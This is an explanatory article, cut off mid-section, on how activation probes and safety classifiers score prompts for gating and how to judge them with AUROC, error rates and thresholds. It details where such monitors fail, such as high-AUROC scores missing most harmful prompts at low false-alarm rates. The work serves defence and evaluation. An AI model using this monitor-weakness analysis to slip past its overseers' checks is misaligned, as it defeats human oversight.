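# How Well a Score Separates Two Classes of Prompts: AUROC, Error Rates and Thresholds for Gating Rules

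## What are a prompt score, a threshold and a gating rule?

A prompt score is a number that a program computes for a prompt, the text a person sends to a language model such as Claude or Gemini. A higher score is meant to indicate one kind of prompt, most often a harmful one, such as a request for help breaking into a company's network. A gating rule, or gate, compares the score with a fixed number, the threshold, and triggers an action when the score is higher. Spam filters work in much the same way. The prompts the gate should act on form the positive class, and those it should leave alone form the negative class. Below, positive usually means harmful and negative usually means harmless.

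Much recent work computes the score from the model's internal state, partly because this costs less. The model already computes this state to answer a prompt, so reusing it for a check adds very little cost. Sending every request to a second model of similar ability could double the cost, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

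### From a prompt to a number

A language model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes this vector through a stack of layers, each of which adds its result to the vector. The running vector at each token is the residual stream, and the numbers in it are activations. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, one of the small models that Llorente-Saguer (2026) examined in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, the vector has 1,024 entries and the stack has 24 layers. A prompt of 50 tokens therefore produces about 1.2 million numbers, which the score has to reduce to one.

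Researchers usually choose a single layer, typically the one that best separates the two classes on some labelled prompts. That layer produces one vector per token, and pooling reduces these to one vector per prompt. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's vector. In these models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token's vector is the only one that can draw on the whole prompt.

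Mean pooling averages over all the tokens, so a harmful sentence buried in a long document hardly moves the average, and tokens without any information dilute it further. For this reason, Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, left out the formatting markers of the chat template, which in one of their datasets made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and were identical in both classes. Maximum pooling keeps the highest value in the prompt, either for each entry of the vector separately or among scores already computed for each token. These two methods do not give the same result. Maximum pooling can pick up a buried harmful sentence, but a single odd token can also trigger the gate.

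No pooling rule is best in every setting. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six rules for spotting conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. Mean pooling and two kinds of weighted average did best, and last-token pooling did consistently badly. Llorente-Saguer got different results on harmful requests. With the prompt wrapped in the chat template, last-token pooling caught 91% of harmful prompts on average, with false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts. On the raw prompt, maximum pooling caught 81% and last-token pooling 69%. The template probably explains much of this difference, since it puts the same closing markers after every request and so gives the model a fixed place at which the request is complete.

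With one vector per prompt, the simplest way to a score is the mean-difference direction, which some papers call difference-of-means or mass-mean. Take a set of labelled prompts, average the vectors of the positive ones (μ₊) and of the negative ones (μ₋), subtract, and scale the result to length 1:

w = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

The score of a new prompt with vector x is its projection onto this direction, s = w · x, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. The score measures how far x reaches along the line from the average harmless prompt towards the average harmful one.

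Suppose, in two dimensions, that the average harmful vector is (4, 3) and the average harmless one is (1, −1). Dividing their difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives w = (0.6, 0.8). A prompt at (2, 1) then scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The average harmful vector scores 4.8 and the average harmless one −0.2, so the midpoint is 2.3 and this prompt is slightly nearer the harmless side. Bajwa and Poesio note that a threshold for one kind of score cannot simply be used for another. Part of the reason is that zero has no special meaning on this scale.

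Cosine similarity is the projection divided by the length of the prompt's vector x, so it depends only on the angle between x and the direction. The prompt at (2, 1) has a cosine of about 0.89. Doubling its vector to (4, 2) doubles the projection to 4.0 but does not change the cosine. Whether ignoring length is an advantage depends on whether length is related to harm.

Scores also come from other places:

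- A trained probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled activations how much weight to give each entry, commonly by logistic regression, and its output is the score.
- A safety classifier is a separate model that developers have trained to judge text (Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and ShieldGemma are public examples), and the probability it assigns to "harmful" can serve as a score.
- Perplexity measures how improbable the model finds the wording of the prompt, which may pick up garbled attack strings but is a poor guide to harmful requests in ordinary English.

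### What the gate does

The gating rule is to act if s > τ, where s is the prompt's score and τ is the threshold. The action can be a refusal, which leaves the user without an answer. It can also be steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs to change its behavior, for example to make it more cautious. Conditional steering methods do this only on prompts whose score passes a threshold. The rule can also send the prompt to a slower check that uses more compute and makes the decision.

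Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe escalation at Anthropic, the company behind Claude. A first classifier that takes little compute screens all traffic and passes whatever looks suspicious to a better one. In one version, the first classifier escalated about 10% of traffic. That rate is tolerable for sorting, though a gate that refused a tenth of all requests would be useless. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds for a similar purpose. The gate passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper one as attacks, and leaves those in between for a language model to decide.

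Commercial systems combine these actions. On its support pages, Anthropic describes automated checks on every request to its models Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The next most capable model may still answer most of the queries that these checks block, in which case one model refuses and another provides a substitute answer.

### Four outcomes and the rates they give

A prompt is either positive or negative, and the gate either acts or does not. That makes four outcomes.

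| | Gate acts | Gate does not act |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (harmful) prompt | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN), a miss |
| Negative (harmless) prompt | false positive (FP), a false alarm | true negative (TN) |

Counting the prompts in each cell gives the rates by which people judge a gate:

- True positive rate: TPR = TP / (TP + FN), the share of positive prompts on which the gate acts. Another name for it is recall.
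- False negative rate: FNR = FN / (TP + FN), the share of positive prompts that the gate misses. It equals 1 − TPR.
- False positive rate: FPR = FP / (FP + TN), the share of negative prompts on which the gate acts.
- Precision: TP / (TP + FP), the share of triggered prompts that are truly positive.

The example used throughout has nine prompts, each scored by a program. The four positives score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the five negatives score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.55, three positives are above the threshold and one (0.4) is below it, while one negative (0.7) is above it and four are below.

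| Threshold 0.55 | Gate acts | Gate does not act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Negative | 1 | 4 | 5 |

So the TPR is 3/4, the FNR is 1/4 and the FPR is 1/5. Precision is also 3/4, because three of the four triggered prompts are harmful, but it equals the TPR only by coincidence. Unlike the other rates, precision is calculated from both classes, so it depends on the base rate, which is the share of positives among incoming prompts. If there were 500 negatives and the TPR and FPR stayed the same, the gate would catch the same three harmful prompts but raise 100 false alarms, and precision would fall to about 3%.

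All of this holds for one threshold. Changing the threshold gives a different pair of TPR and FPR, called an operating point. AUROC, the usual summary of a score, covers all thresholds.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes a classifier that Anthropic built with help from the US National Nuclear Security Administration. In tests, it caught 94.8% of nuclear weapons queries (a TPR of 0.948), missed 5.2% (an FNR of 0.052) and raised no false alarms (an observed FPR of zero). The FPR could be higher on a different set of prompts.

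The rates also depend on how positive prompts are identified. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation right after answering and flags suspicious ones for offline review. Its reported catch rate is 78%, or 94% for high-priority cases, with a false positive rate of 1%. But the 78% is a share of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, so it excludes harmful conversations that both systems missed.

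### What the errors cost

When a refusing gate produces a false positive, an ordinary user gets no answer. With a fallback, the user gets a weaker answer, which is a milder loss but can still be common. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announces an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. The questions the company expects to stop triggering fallbacks include everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. This implies that the company now considers most of the earlier fallbacks unnecessary. A false positive on a steering gate may be harder to notice, since the user gets an answer and has nothing to compare it with.

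False positives are a problem for operators as well. Cunningham and colleagues write that the system before theirs refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which limited its use in practice. Theirs refuses 0.05%. Some of these refusals were surely correct, but when nearly all traffic is harmless, many will have been false positives. If the gate only escalates, a false positive leads to one run of the second check, and the user may never know. McKenzie and colleagues base much of their case for using low-compute probes as first filters on this difference between refusing and escalating.

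In a false negative, the operator's model helps with a harmful prompt. This does not directly harm the ordinary user, but it may harm people who have never used the model. In a two-stage system, a miss at the first stage is also final, because the prompt never reaches the better classifier. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set their first threshold to flag the vast majority of their internal attack examples, and accepted the extra false alarms.

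How to weigh the two errors is a judgement about the product. When Kramár and colleagues set their threshold, they counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. An operator worried about a rarer and more serious harm could reasonably give misses more weight than false alarms.

### Why three sets of prompts

A table of outcomes is a fair test only if none of its prompts were used to build the gate. Building the gate involves fitting the score and setting the threshold. Each step needs its own set of labelled prompts, and the final test needs a third.

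A score's measured separation can be most inflated when it is computed on the same prompts used to fit the score. This can happen even if the activations contain no information about harm. If 100 "harmful" and 100 "harmless" vectors each have 1,024 independent random entries with standard deviation 1, the two averages will still differ by chance. The difference in each entry has a variance of 2/100, so the length of the difference over all 1,024 entries is about √(1,024 × 2/100), or 4.5. When the same 200 vectors are projected onto this mean-difference direction, they form two groups whose means are about 4.5 standard deviations apart, which looks like almost perfect separation. New vectors from the same source show no gap. The entries of real activations are far from independent, so the inflation is usually smaller, but any score looks better on the prompts used to fit it.

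Setting the threshold has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Someone who wants no false alarms in the nine-prompt example would put the threshold at 0.75, just above the highest-scoring negative. The FPR on those five negatives is then 0/5, but only because the threshold was chosen to exclude them, and the next harmless prompt may well score 0.8. For this reason, a calibration set of labelled prompts is used to place the threshold, and a separate test set is used to measure how it performs.

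Kramár and colleagues put no prompt in more than one of their three sets, and they also draw the test prompts from different sources. The ordinary traffic they use to set the threshold contains no coding requests, while the short ordinary prompts in the test set are all coding requests. Near-duplicates also need to be kept in the same set. Bajwa and Poesio built their deception examples in pairs around the same fact, one with an honest instruction and one with a deceptive instruction, and set aside a fifth of the facts for testing. A random split of the examples could have put one example from a pair in the training set and the other in the test set.

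A study that uses three sets of prompts may still not have a calibrated threshold. Llorente-Saguer fits directions on 100 prompts per class, uses another 50 per class to choose the layer, and evaluates on 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts. The catch rates at a 1% false positive rate come from the evaluation prompts themselves, so they show what the score could achieve with a threshold in exactly the right place. With a threshold fixed beforehand, the false positive rate could be above or below 1%.

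## What does AUROC measure, and how is it computed?

To compare scores before choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, abbreviated AUROC or, in many papers, AUC. The curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random positive prompt scores higher than a random negative one.

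### Building the curve

We can draw a curve from the nine prompts in the running example. We start with the threshold above all the scores, so that the gate acts on no prompts, and lower it past one prompt at a time. Each positive prompt it passes raises the TPR by 1/4, and each negative prompt raises the FPR by 1/5.

| Threshold | Prompt that now triggers the gate | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
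| 0.95 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | positive, 0.9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.75 | positive, 0.8 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.65 | negative, 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 0.55 | positive, 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 0.45 | negative, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 0.35 | positive, 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | negative, 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.15 | negative, 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | negative, 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The curve plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis. Each positive prompt moves it a step up and each negative prompt moves it a step to the right, so it forms a staircase from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If a score ranks every positive above every negative, the curve climbs straight to the top left corner before moving right, and the area under it is 1. A score unrelated to the class passes positives and negatives at about the same rate, so its curve stays near the diagonal and the area is about 0.5. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*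 (2026), a set of tutorials, plots the true negative rate (1 − FPR) instead of the FPR, which mirrors the curve but doesn't change the area.

Only the steps to the right add area. There are five of them, each 0.2 wide, and the height of each is the TPR at that moment:

0.2 × (0.50 + 0.75 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.85

The AUROC is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 1, with each FPR weighted equally. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) lists this among several interpretations. A gate that refuses requests usually has to operate below 1% FPR, and that range can add at most 0.01 to the AUROC.

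### Counting pairs

Counting pairs gives the same number without a curve. Four positives and five negatives make 20 positive-negative pairs. The positives at 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore all five negatives, the one at 0.6 outscores all but the negative at 0.7, and the one at 0.4 outscores three. The positive therefore scores higher in 5 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 17 of the 20 pairs, which is 0.85.

To see why the two results must agree, divide the plot into a grid with one row for each positive prompt and one column for each negative prompt. Each of the 20 cells has an area of 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/20 and belongs to one pair. Now take the column of the negative at 0.7. When the falling threshold reaches this prompt, the curve has already risen by one row for every positive with a higher score. There are two of those (0.9 and 0.8), so two cells of the column lie under the curve. The same reasoning holds in every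 column, so the number of cells under the curve equals the number of correctly ordered pairs. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives,

AUROC = U / (n₊ × n₋)

where U is the number of pairs in which the positive scores higher. Statisticians know U as the Mann-Whitney statistic, or in a slightly different form as the Wilcoxon statistic, and use it to test whether one group tends to have larger values than another.

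Counting pairs one by one is slow for large datasets. Llorente-Saguer's evaluation set of 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts has 502,500 pairs. Programs sort the scores instead. When the nine scores in the example are ranked from 1 (lowest) to 9 (highest), the positives have ranks 9, 8, 6 and 4, which add up to 27. If the four positives had the lowest scores, their ranks would add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. U is the difference between these two sums, 17.

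A tied pair counts as half. Suppose a coarser scorer gave the positive at 0.6 and the negative at 0.7 the same score of 0.65. That pair would count ½ instead of 0, and the AUROC would be 17.5/20 = 0.875. The threshold would pass both prompts at once, so the curve would cut their cell on the plot in half diagonally.

Ties matter most when someone computes the AUROC from a gate's decisions instead of its scores. With the threshold at 0.55, every score above it becomes 1 and every other score becomes 0. Twelve pairs are then in the right order, one (the positive at 0.4 and the negative at 0.7) is in the wrong order, and seven are tied, which gives 15.5/20 = 0.775. This number equals (1 + TPR − FPR)/2 and describes the gate at that one threshold, not the underlying score.

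Radar engineers devised the ROC curve during the Second World War, which explains the word "receiver" in its name. Psychologists adopted it for experiments in which a person gets two stimuli, one of pure noise and one with a signal added, and must pick the one with the signal. Green and Swets showed that the area under the curve equals the share of correct choices, and Bamber later connected the area to the Mann-Whitney statistic. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, brought these results together for radiologists. In their example, one reader rated 109 brain scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a scale from 1 to 5. The area under the plotted points and the Mann-Whitney calculation over pairs of scans both gave 0.893.

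Hanley and McNeil stress that the equivalence needs no assumption about the shape of the two distributions, but a coarse rating scale can still affect the measured area. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings had an area of 0.911, and they attribute the gap to the small number of rating categories. A language model that grades prompts from 1 to 5 may well have the same problem.

### Changes that leave the AUROC the same

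AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score, adding 100 to it, taking its logarithm or turning it into a probability with the logistic function leaves the example's AUROC at 0.85, because these transformations are all strictly increasing. Switching from projection to cosine similarity can change the AUROC. It divides each prompt's score by the length of that prompt's vector, and because the lengths differ, two prompts can change places.

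A high AUROC therefore doesn't mean that the scores can be read as probabilities. A probe that assigned 0.31 to every harmful prompt and 0.29 to every harmless one would have an AUROC of 1, but a gate with the common default threshold of 0.5 would miss every harmful prompt. Any threshold between 0.29 and 0.31 would separate the two classes, but the AUROC doesn't show where to set it. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* also points out that two classifiers with the same AUROC can perform differently at the threshold that matters to the user.

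The base rate doesn't affect the AUROC either. If we replace each of the five negatives with 100 copies, 1,700 of the 2,000 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC stays at 0.85. Precision falls sharply, as calculated earlier. The AUROC is independent of the base rate only if the mix of prompts within each class stays the same. If real traffic contains a larger share of alarming but harmless questions than the test set did, such as a nurse asking about overdoses, the distribution of negative scores changes, and so does the AUROC.

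### Values below 0.5

Multiplying every score by −1 reverses the order of every pair, so an AUROC of A becomes 1 − A. In the example, 0.85 becomes 0.15. An AUROC below 0.5 therefore means that the score separates the classes in the opposite direction from the one expected. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) interprets such values this way for activations projected onto a line.

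Whether to correct for this depends on where the score comes from. The sign of a randomly drawn direction is arbitrary, so it makes sense to report the effective AUROC, max(A, 1 − A), which is 0.85 for both versions of the example. A mean-difference direction points toward the harmful class. If its AUROC on new prompts is 0.15, the relation between direction and class has reversed, and a gate built on it would act mainly on harmless prompts. Reporting an effective AUROC of 0.85 would hide this failure.

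Taking the larger of two values also inflates the result for a score that contains no information. With 50 prompts per class and no ties, the AUROC of such a score varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.058, so its effective AUROC averages about 0.55. This makes 0.5 too low a baseline for an effective AUROC, and the right comparison is with the effective AUROCs of other directions.

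It is cleaner to fix a score's sign before looking at the labels. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares probes with a model's own confidence as ways of detecting errors. It flips the signs of two confidence scores in advance so that a higher value always indicates an error, and concludes that any AUROC still below 0.5 is "genuinely non-predictive". That is right for values near 0.5, but an AUROC far below 0.5 would still be informative, in the opposite direction to the one expected.

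### The formula for normal distributions

When both classes have bell-shaped scores, a short formula connects the AUROC to the distance between them. Suppose positive scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and negative scores one with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. Draw one score from each, independently, and subtract the negative from the positive. The difference D is again normal. Its mean is μ₁ − μ₀, and since variances of independent quantities add up, its variance is σ₁² + σ₀². The pair is in the right order when D is above zero, so

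AUROC = P(D > 0) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If both classes have the same standard deviation σ, the distance between the means in units of σ is d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ, and the formula becomes

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

The formula includes √2 because comparing two prompts involves the random variation of both. *HalluTracer* (2026), which predicts from a model's activations whether its answer will be true, uses an equivalent formula and assumes only that the difference D is normal.

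In the nine-prompt example, the positives have a mean of 0.675 and a variance of about 0.049, and the negatives have a mean of 0.36 and a variance of 0.058. The formula gives an AUROC of Φ(0.315/0.327) = Φ(0.96), or 0.83, compared with 0.85 from counting. The formula gives an AUROC of 0.999 for the gap of about 4.5 standard deviations that the mean-difference direction produced from pure noise.

The formula can go wrong when a class mixes different kinds of text. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) works out a case in which only a share α of the texts in each class carries any signal, while the rest score around the midpoint. If s is the distance between the texts that do carry the signal, in standard deviations, then averaging over the possible kinds of pair gives

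AUROC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

With s = 2.90, the AUROC is 0.98 if every text carries the signal. If half of them carry it, the three terms are about 0.245, 0.424 and 0.125, which add up to an AUROC of 0.79. An AUROC of 0.79 can therefore mean a moderate separation of all prompts or a strong separation of some of them, and a histogram of the scores will usually show which.

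### Related measures of separation

Papers also report separation as Cohen's d, the difference between the two sample means divided by the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread within the two classes. It estimates the same quantity as d′ from signal detection theory, and is 1.35 in the nine-prompt example. Doubling every score leaves d unchanged, but d depends on how far apart the scores are, while the AUROC depends only on their order. If the highest positive scored 90 instead of 0.9, the AUROC would still be 0.85 because the order would be the same, but d would drop to 0.77 because the outlier increases the standard deviation by a larger factor than the difference between the means.

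The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two classes' cumulative score distributions. For a gate that acts on high scores, this gap is the largest value of TPR − FPR across all thresholds. *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) describes it as the greatest vertical distance between the ROC curve and the diagonal, and medical researchers call it Youden's index. In the example it is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, at a threshold of 0.35.

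It measures the size of a difference, unlike the associated significance test. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) makes this distinction for the AUROC as well, noting that neither number adjusts for sample size, whereas the test does. With 10,000 prompts in each class, a gap of 0.03 is statistically significant at the 0.1% level, but a gate with a TPR only three points above its FPR would have no practical use.

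The overlap coefficient is the area that lies under both classes' density curves. It ranges from 0, when the classes share no scores, to 1, when their distributions are identical. Like the AUROC, it does not change when a smooth, strictly increasing function transforms the scores, as *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples* notes.

For normal scores with equal variances, any one of these measures determines the others. For example, if the AUROC is 0.98, then d′ is about 2.90, because Φ(2.054) is 0.98 and d′ is 2.054 × √2. Lowering the threshold increases TPR − FPR as long as the positive density is higher than the negative density, so the difference is largest where the two densities cross. With equal variances, they cross halfway between the means, 1.45 standard deviations from each. The TPR there is Φ(1.45), or about 0.927, and the FPR is about 0.073, so the largest difference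 is about 0.85. The overlap is about 0.15, the sum of the fraction of negatives above the midpoint and the fraction of positives below it, each about 0.073.

| AUROC | d′ | Largest TPR − FPR | Overlap | FPR and FNR at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 31% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 18% |
| 0.98 | 2.90 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 5% |

Near the top of the AUROC's range, small increases correspond to large relative reductions in error. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 removes almost a third of the errors at the midpoint threshold. At that threshold, a score with an AUROC of 0.98 still triggers on 7% of harmless prompts.

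In the table, the overlap is always 1 minus the largest TPR − FPR. *Transformation models for ROC analysis* (2022) presents this as a general identity, but *Generalized confidence intervals for the covariate-specific overlap coefficient* (2026) correctly restricts it to densities that cross only once, which for normal scores means equal variances. Suppose both classes have a mean of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for the negatives and 3 for the positives. The densities then cross twice, at about −1.57 and 1.57. The largest TPR − FPR is 0.24, so the identity would give an overlap of 0.76, but the actual overlap is 0.52. Very high and very low scores both point to a positive prompt, yet the AUROC is exactly 0.5 because the ROC curve, as usually defined, assumes a gate that acts only on high scores. *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* warns that such a rule may not be the best use of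 a score.

Conversions therefore need care when the distributions are skewed or have different spreads. Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, simulated eight combinations of mean difference, spread and skewness, at six sample sizes. One of their measures, the common language effect size, is another name for the AUROC, and psychologists often calculate it from d with the normal formula. This measure, d and an overlap calculated from d all correlated with one another above 0.90, but an overlap estimated directly from the data correlated with them at only 0.43 to 0.58. The measures derived from d were also considerably biased in the cases with skew and unequal spreads. Anyone who has the scores can avoid the problem by counting pairs. The formulas are mainly useful for getting a rough idea of what a published AUROC implies when the scores are unavailable.

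### Why probing studies prefer AUROC to accuracy

Accuracy, the share of prompts that a classifier labels correctly, requires a threshold, and different probes do not share one. If Bajwa and Poesio had cut all their scores at zero, they would have penalised the mean-difference probes for an arbitrary offset. They also did not consider a threshold comparable between the training data and data of a different kind. They chose AUROC because it depends only on the order of the scores, which they argue, following McKenzie and colleagues, is what matters for monitoring.

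Unequal class sizes are another reason to use AUROC rather than accuracy. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) tests whether a model's representations of skin images reveal which of two collections an image came from. One collection is about 2.2 times as large as the other, so a classifier that always named the larger one would be right 69% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5.

These are good reasons for comparing layers, directions or fitting methods by AUROC. They are weaker reasons for judging a gate by it, because a gate needs a threshold. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tests probes for correct medical answers on the same facts in textbook language and in other registers, such as a patient's own words or a clinical note. At a fixed cutoff of 0.5, accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.74 on textbook language and from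 0.54 to 0.68 on the other registers. The paper concludes that a threshold tuned on one register does not transfer to another, even where the AUROC does. A change of style can shift all the scores up or down without changing their order, and this shift does not affect an AUROC calculated separately for each style.

### Hand's objection

The statistician David Hand raised a more basic objection, that AUROC is "fundamentally incoherent" as a measure of classification performance because it implicitly weighs misses against false alarms differently for different classifiers. He writes that how much worse a miss is than a false alarm depends on the problem and cannot depend on the classifier. He compares using AUROC to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the height of the person.

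Let r be the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, and suppose both classes are equally common. The expected cost is lowest when the gate acts on exactly those prompts whose score is more than r times as likely among positives as among negatives. Each value of r therefore has its own best threshold, and averaging over thresholds amounts to averaging over values of r. Hand shows that the AUROC is equivalent to such an average, with each threshold weighted by how many prompts score near it, so the weights come from the classifier's own scores.

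For example, when a score is normally distributed with equal variance in both classes, the best threshold is ln(r)/d′ standard deviations above the midpoint between the class means. For r = 10, the weighting that Kramár and colleagues used, the threshold is 2.30 for a weak score with a d′ of 1 and 0.79 for a strong one with a d′ of 2.90. About 2% of all prompts score above the threshold with the weak score and about 38% with the strong one. These percentages are also the weights that the two AUROCs give to situations in which a false alarm is more than ten times as bad as a miss.

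Hand proposed the H measure instead, which averages over one fixed distribution of costs for all classifiers. The user has to choose that distribution. Hand first suggested a default that was symmetric around equal costs, and *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) replaced it with an asymmetric one for problems with unequal class sizes.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the objection does not affect the AUROC as a measure of ranking. The probability that a random positive outscores a random negative involves no costs and means the same for every classifier. They also defend it as a measure of classification. Hand assumes that the user always finds the best threshold for the costs at hand, which they consider too optimistic, since the best threshold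 on validation data may not be the best one on new data. If the threshold is instead the score of a randomly drawn example, and all cost proportions are equally likely, then with equally common classes

expected loss = (1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4

and the distribution of costs is the same for every classifier. The price of this coherence is an odd user, one who sets thresholds without regard to costs. Even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4 under this rule, because most of the randomly chosen thresholds are bad ones.

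Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate ...*, answered that the incoherence remains even without mentioning costs. If each score is converted into the probability that the prompt is positive, the AUROC still averages over a different distribution of threshold probabilities for each classifier. They accepted that the AUROC is coherent when resources allow a closer look at only a fixed share of cases, because the threshold then has to follow from the scores, although the AUROC treats every possible share as equally likely.

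A gate that escalates a set share of traffic to a second classifier fits that description better than a gate that refuses requests. But an operator who has the capacity to escalate 10% of traffic has no reason to average over other shares. Hand and Anagnostopoulos recommend that anyone who knows the share in advance use measures based on counts at the resulting threshold, such as the TPR.

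## Why can a score with a high AUROC still miss most harmful prompts?

FPRs below 1%, where a refusing gate usually has to operate, contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A score that does badly in this range and well elsewhere can therefore still have an AUROC close to 1.

Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 harmless prompts score above every harmful prompt, and the other 980 score below all of them. If we pair each harmful prompt with each harmless one, the harmful prompt scores higher in 98% of the pairs, so the AUROC is 0.98. An operator who accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts has to set the threshold so that only ten of them score above it. Those ten are among the top 20, so the threshold is higher than every harmful prompt's score and the gate misses all the harmful prompts.

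This case is extreme, but it leads to a general bound. If the TPR at a given FPR f is t, the ROC curve is at most t high up to f and at most 1 high after it. The AUROC is therefore at most f × t + (1 − f), which gives

t ≥ (AUROC − (1 − f)) / f

With f = 0.01, an AUROC of 0.995 guarantees a TPR of at least 0.5. An AUROC of 0.99 or less guarantees nothing.

### TPR at a fixed FPR for normal scores

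Real scores are rarely that lopsided. A more realistic example is the model behind the AUROC formula, in which scores are normally distributed with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ for positives, and mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ for negatives.

The threshold comes first. It has to leave a share f of the negatives above it. If z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability f (2.326 for f = 1%), the threshold is τ = μ₀ + σ₀z. The TPR is then the share of positives above τ:

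TPR = 1 − Φ((τ − μ₁)/σ₁) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀ − σ₀z)/σ₁)

With an AUROC of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, the means are 2.90 apart. The threshold lies 2.33 above the negative mean and 0.58 below the positive mean. The TPR is therefore Φ(0.58), or 0.72, so the gate misses 28% of harmful prompts.

Now suppose the negatives are more spread out than the positives, with σ₀ = 1.3 and σ₁ = 0.6. For the AUROC to stay at 0.98, the means have to be 2.054 × √(1.3² + 0.6²) = 2.94 apart, almost the same distance as before. But the threshold is 1.3 × 2.326 = 3.02 above the negative mean, which is higher than the average harmful prompt's score, and the TPR drops to 0.44. If the two spreads are swapped, the threshold is only 1.40 above the negative mean and the TPR is 0.88.

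| AUROC 0.98 in every row | TPR at 0.1% FPR | at 1% | at 5% | at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spreads | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Wide negatives (σ₀ = 1.3, σ₁ = 0.6) | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Wide positives (σ₀ = 0.6, σ₁ = 1.3) | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Swapping the spreads does not affect the AUROC because its formula contains them only in the sum σ₀² + σ₁². In the TPR formula, σ₀ is multiplied by z, which grows as the permitted FPR shrinks. A wide negative class has a long upper tail of harmless prompts with high scores, and a low FPR requires a threshold above nearly all of them. The narrow positive class lowers the TPR further, because few harmful prompts reach the threshold once it is above the positive mean. At an FPR of 10%, the order of the rows is different, and the score with wide negatives has the highest TPR of the three. In the AUROC, this advantage offsets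 its lower TPR at low FPRs.

Even when the two classes have equal spreads, each additional 0.001 of AUROC around 0.98 adds about 0.01 to the TPR at 1% FPR. A gate with an AUROC that rounds to 0.98 could therefore catch anywhere from 67% to 77% of harmful prompts at that FPR.

Some gates also need an FPR well below 1%. Cunningham and colleagues' system, for example, refuses 0.05% of production traffic. At an FPR of 0.05%, a score with equal spreads and an AUROC of 0.98 would catch about 35% of harmful prompts. To catch 90%, it would need an AUROC of about 0.9994.

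### Measurements on 12 models

Llorente-Saguer measured both numbers for the same scores in four families of small open models (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3), with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Each family has three variants: the base model, the instruction-tuned version, and a copy of that version from which other developers had removed the tendency to refuse.

The 100 harmful prompts used to fit each direction come from AdvBench, a collection of direct harmful instructions, and the 100 harmless prompts come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The evaluation also uses three sources that were not used in fitting. HarmBench and JailbreakBench contain harmful requests, while XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about how to kill a computer process.

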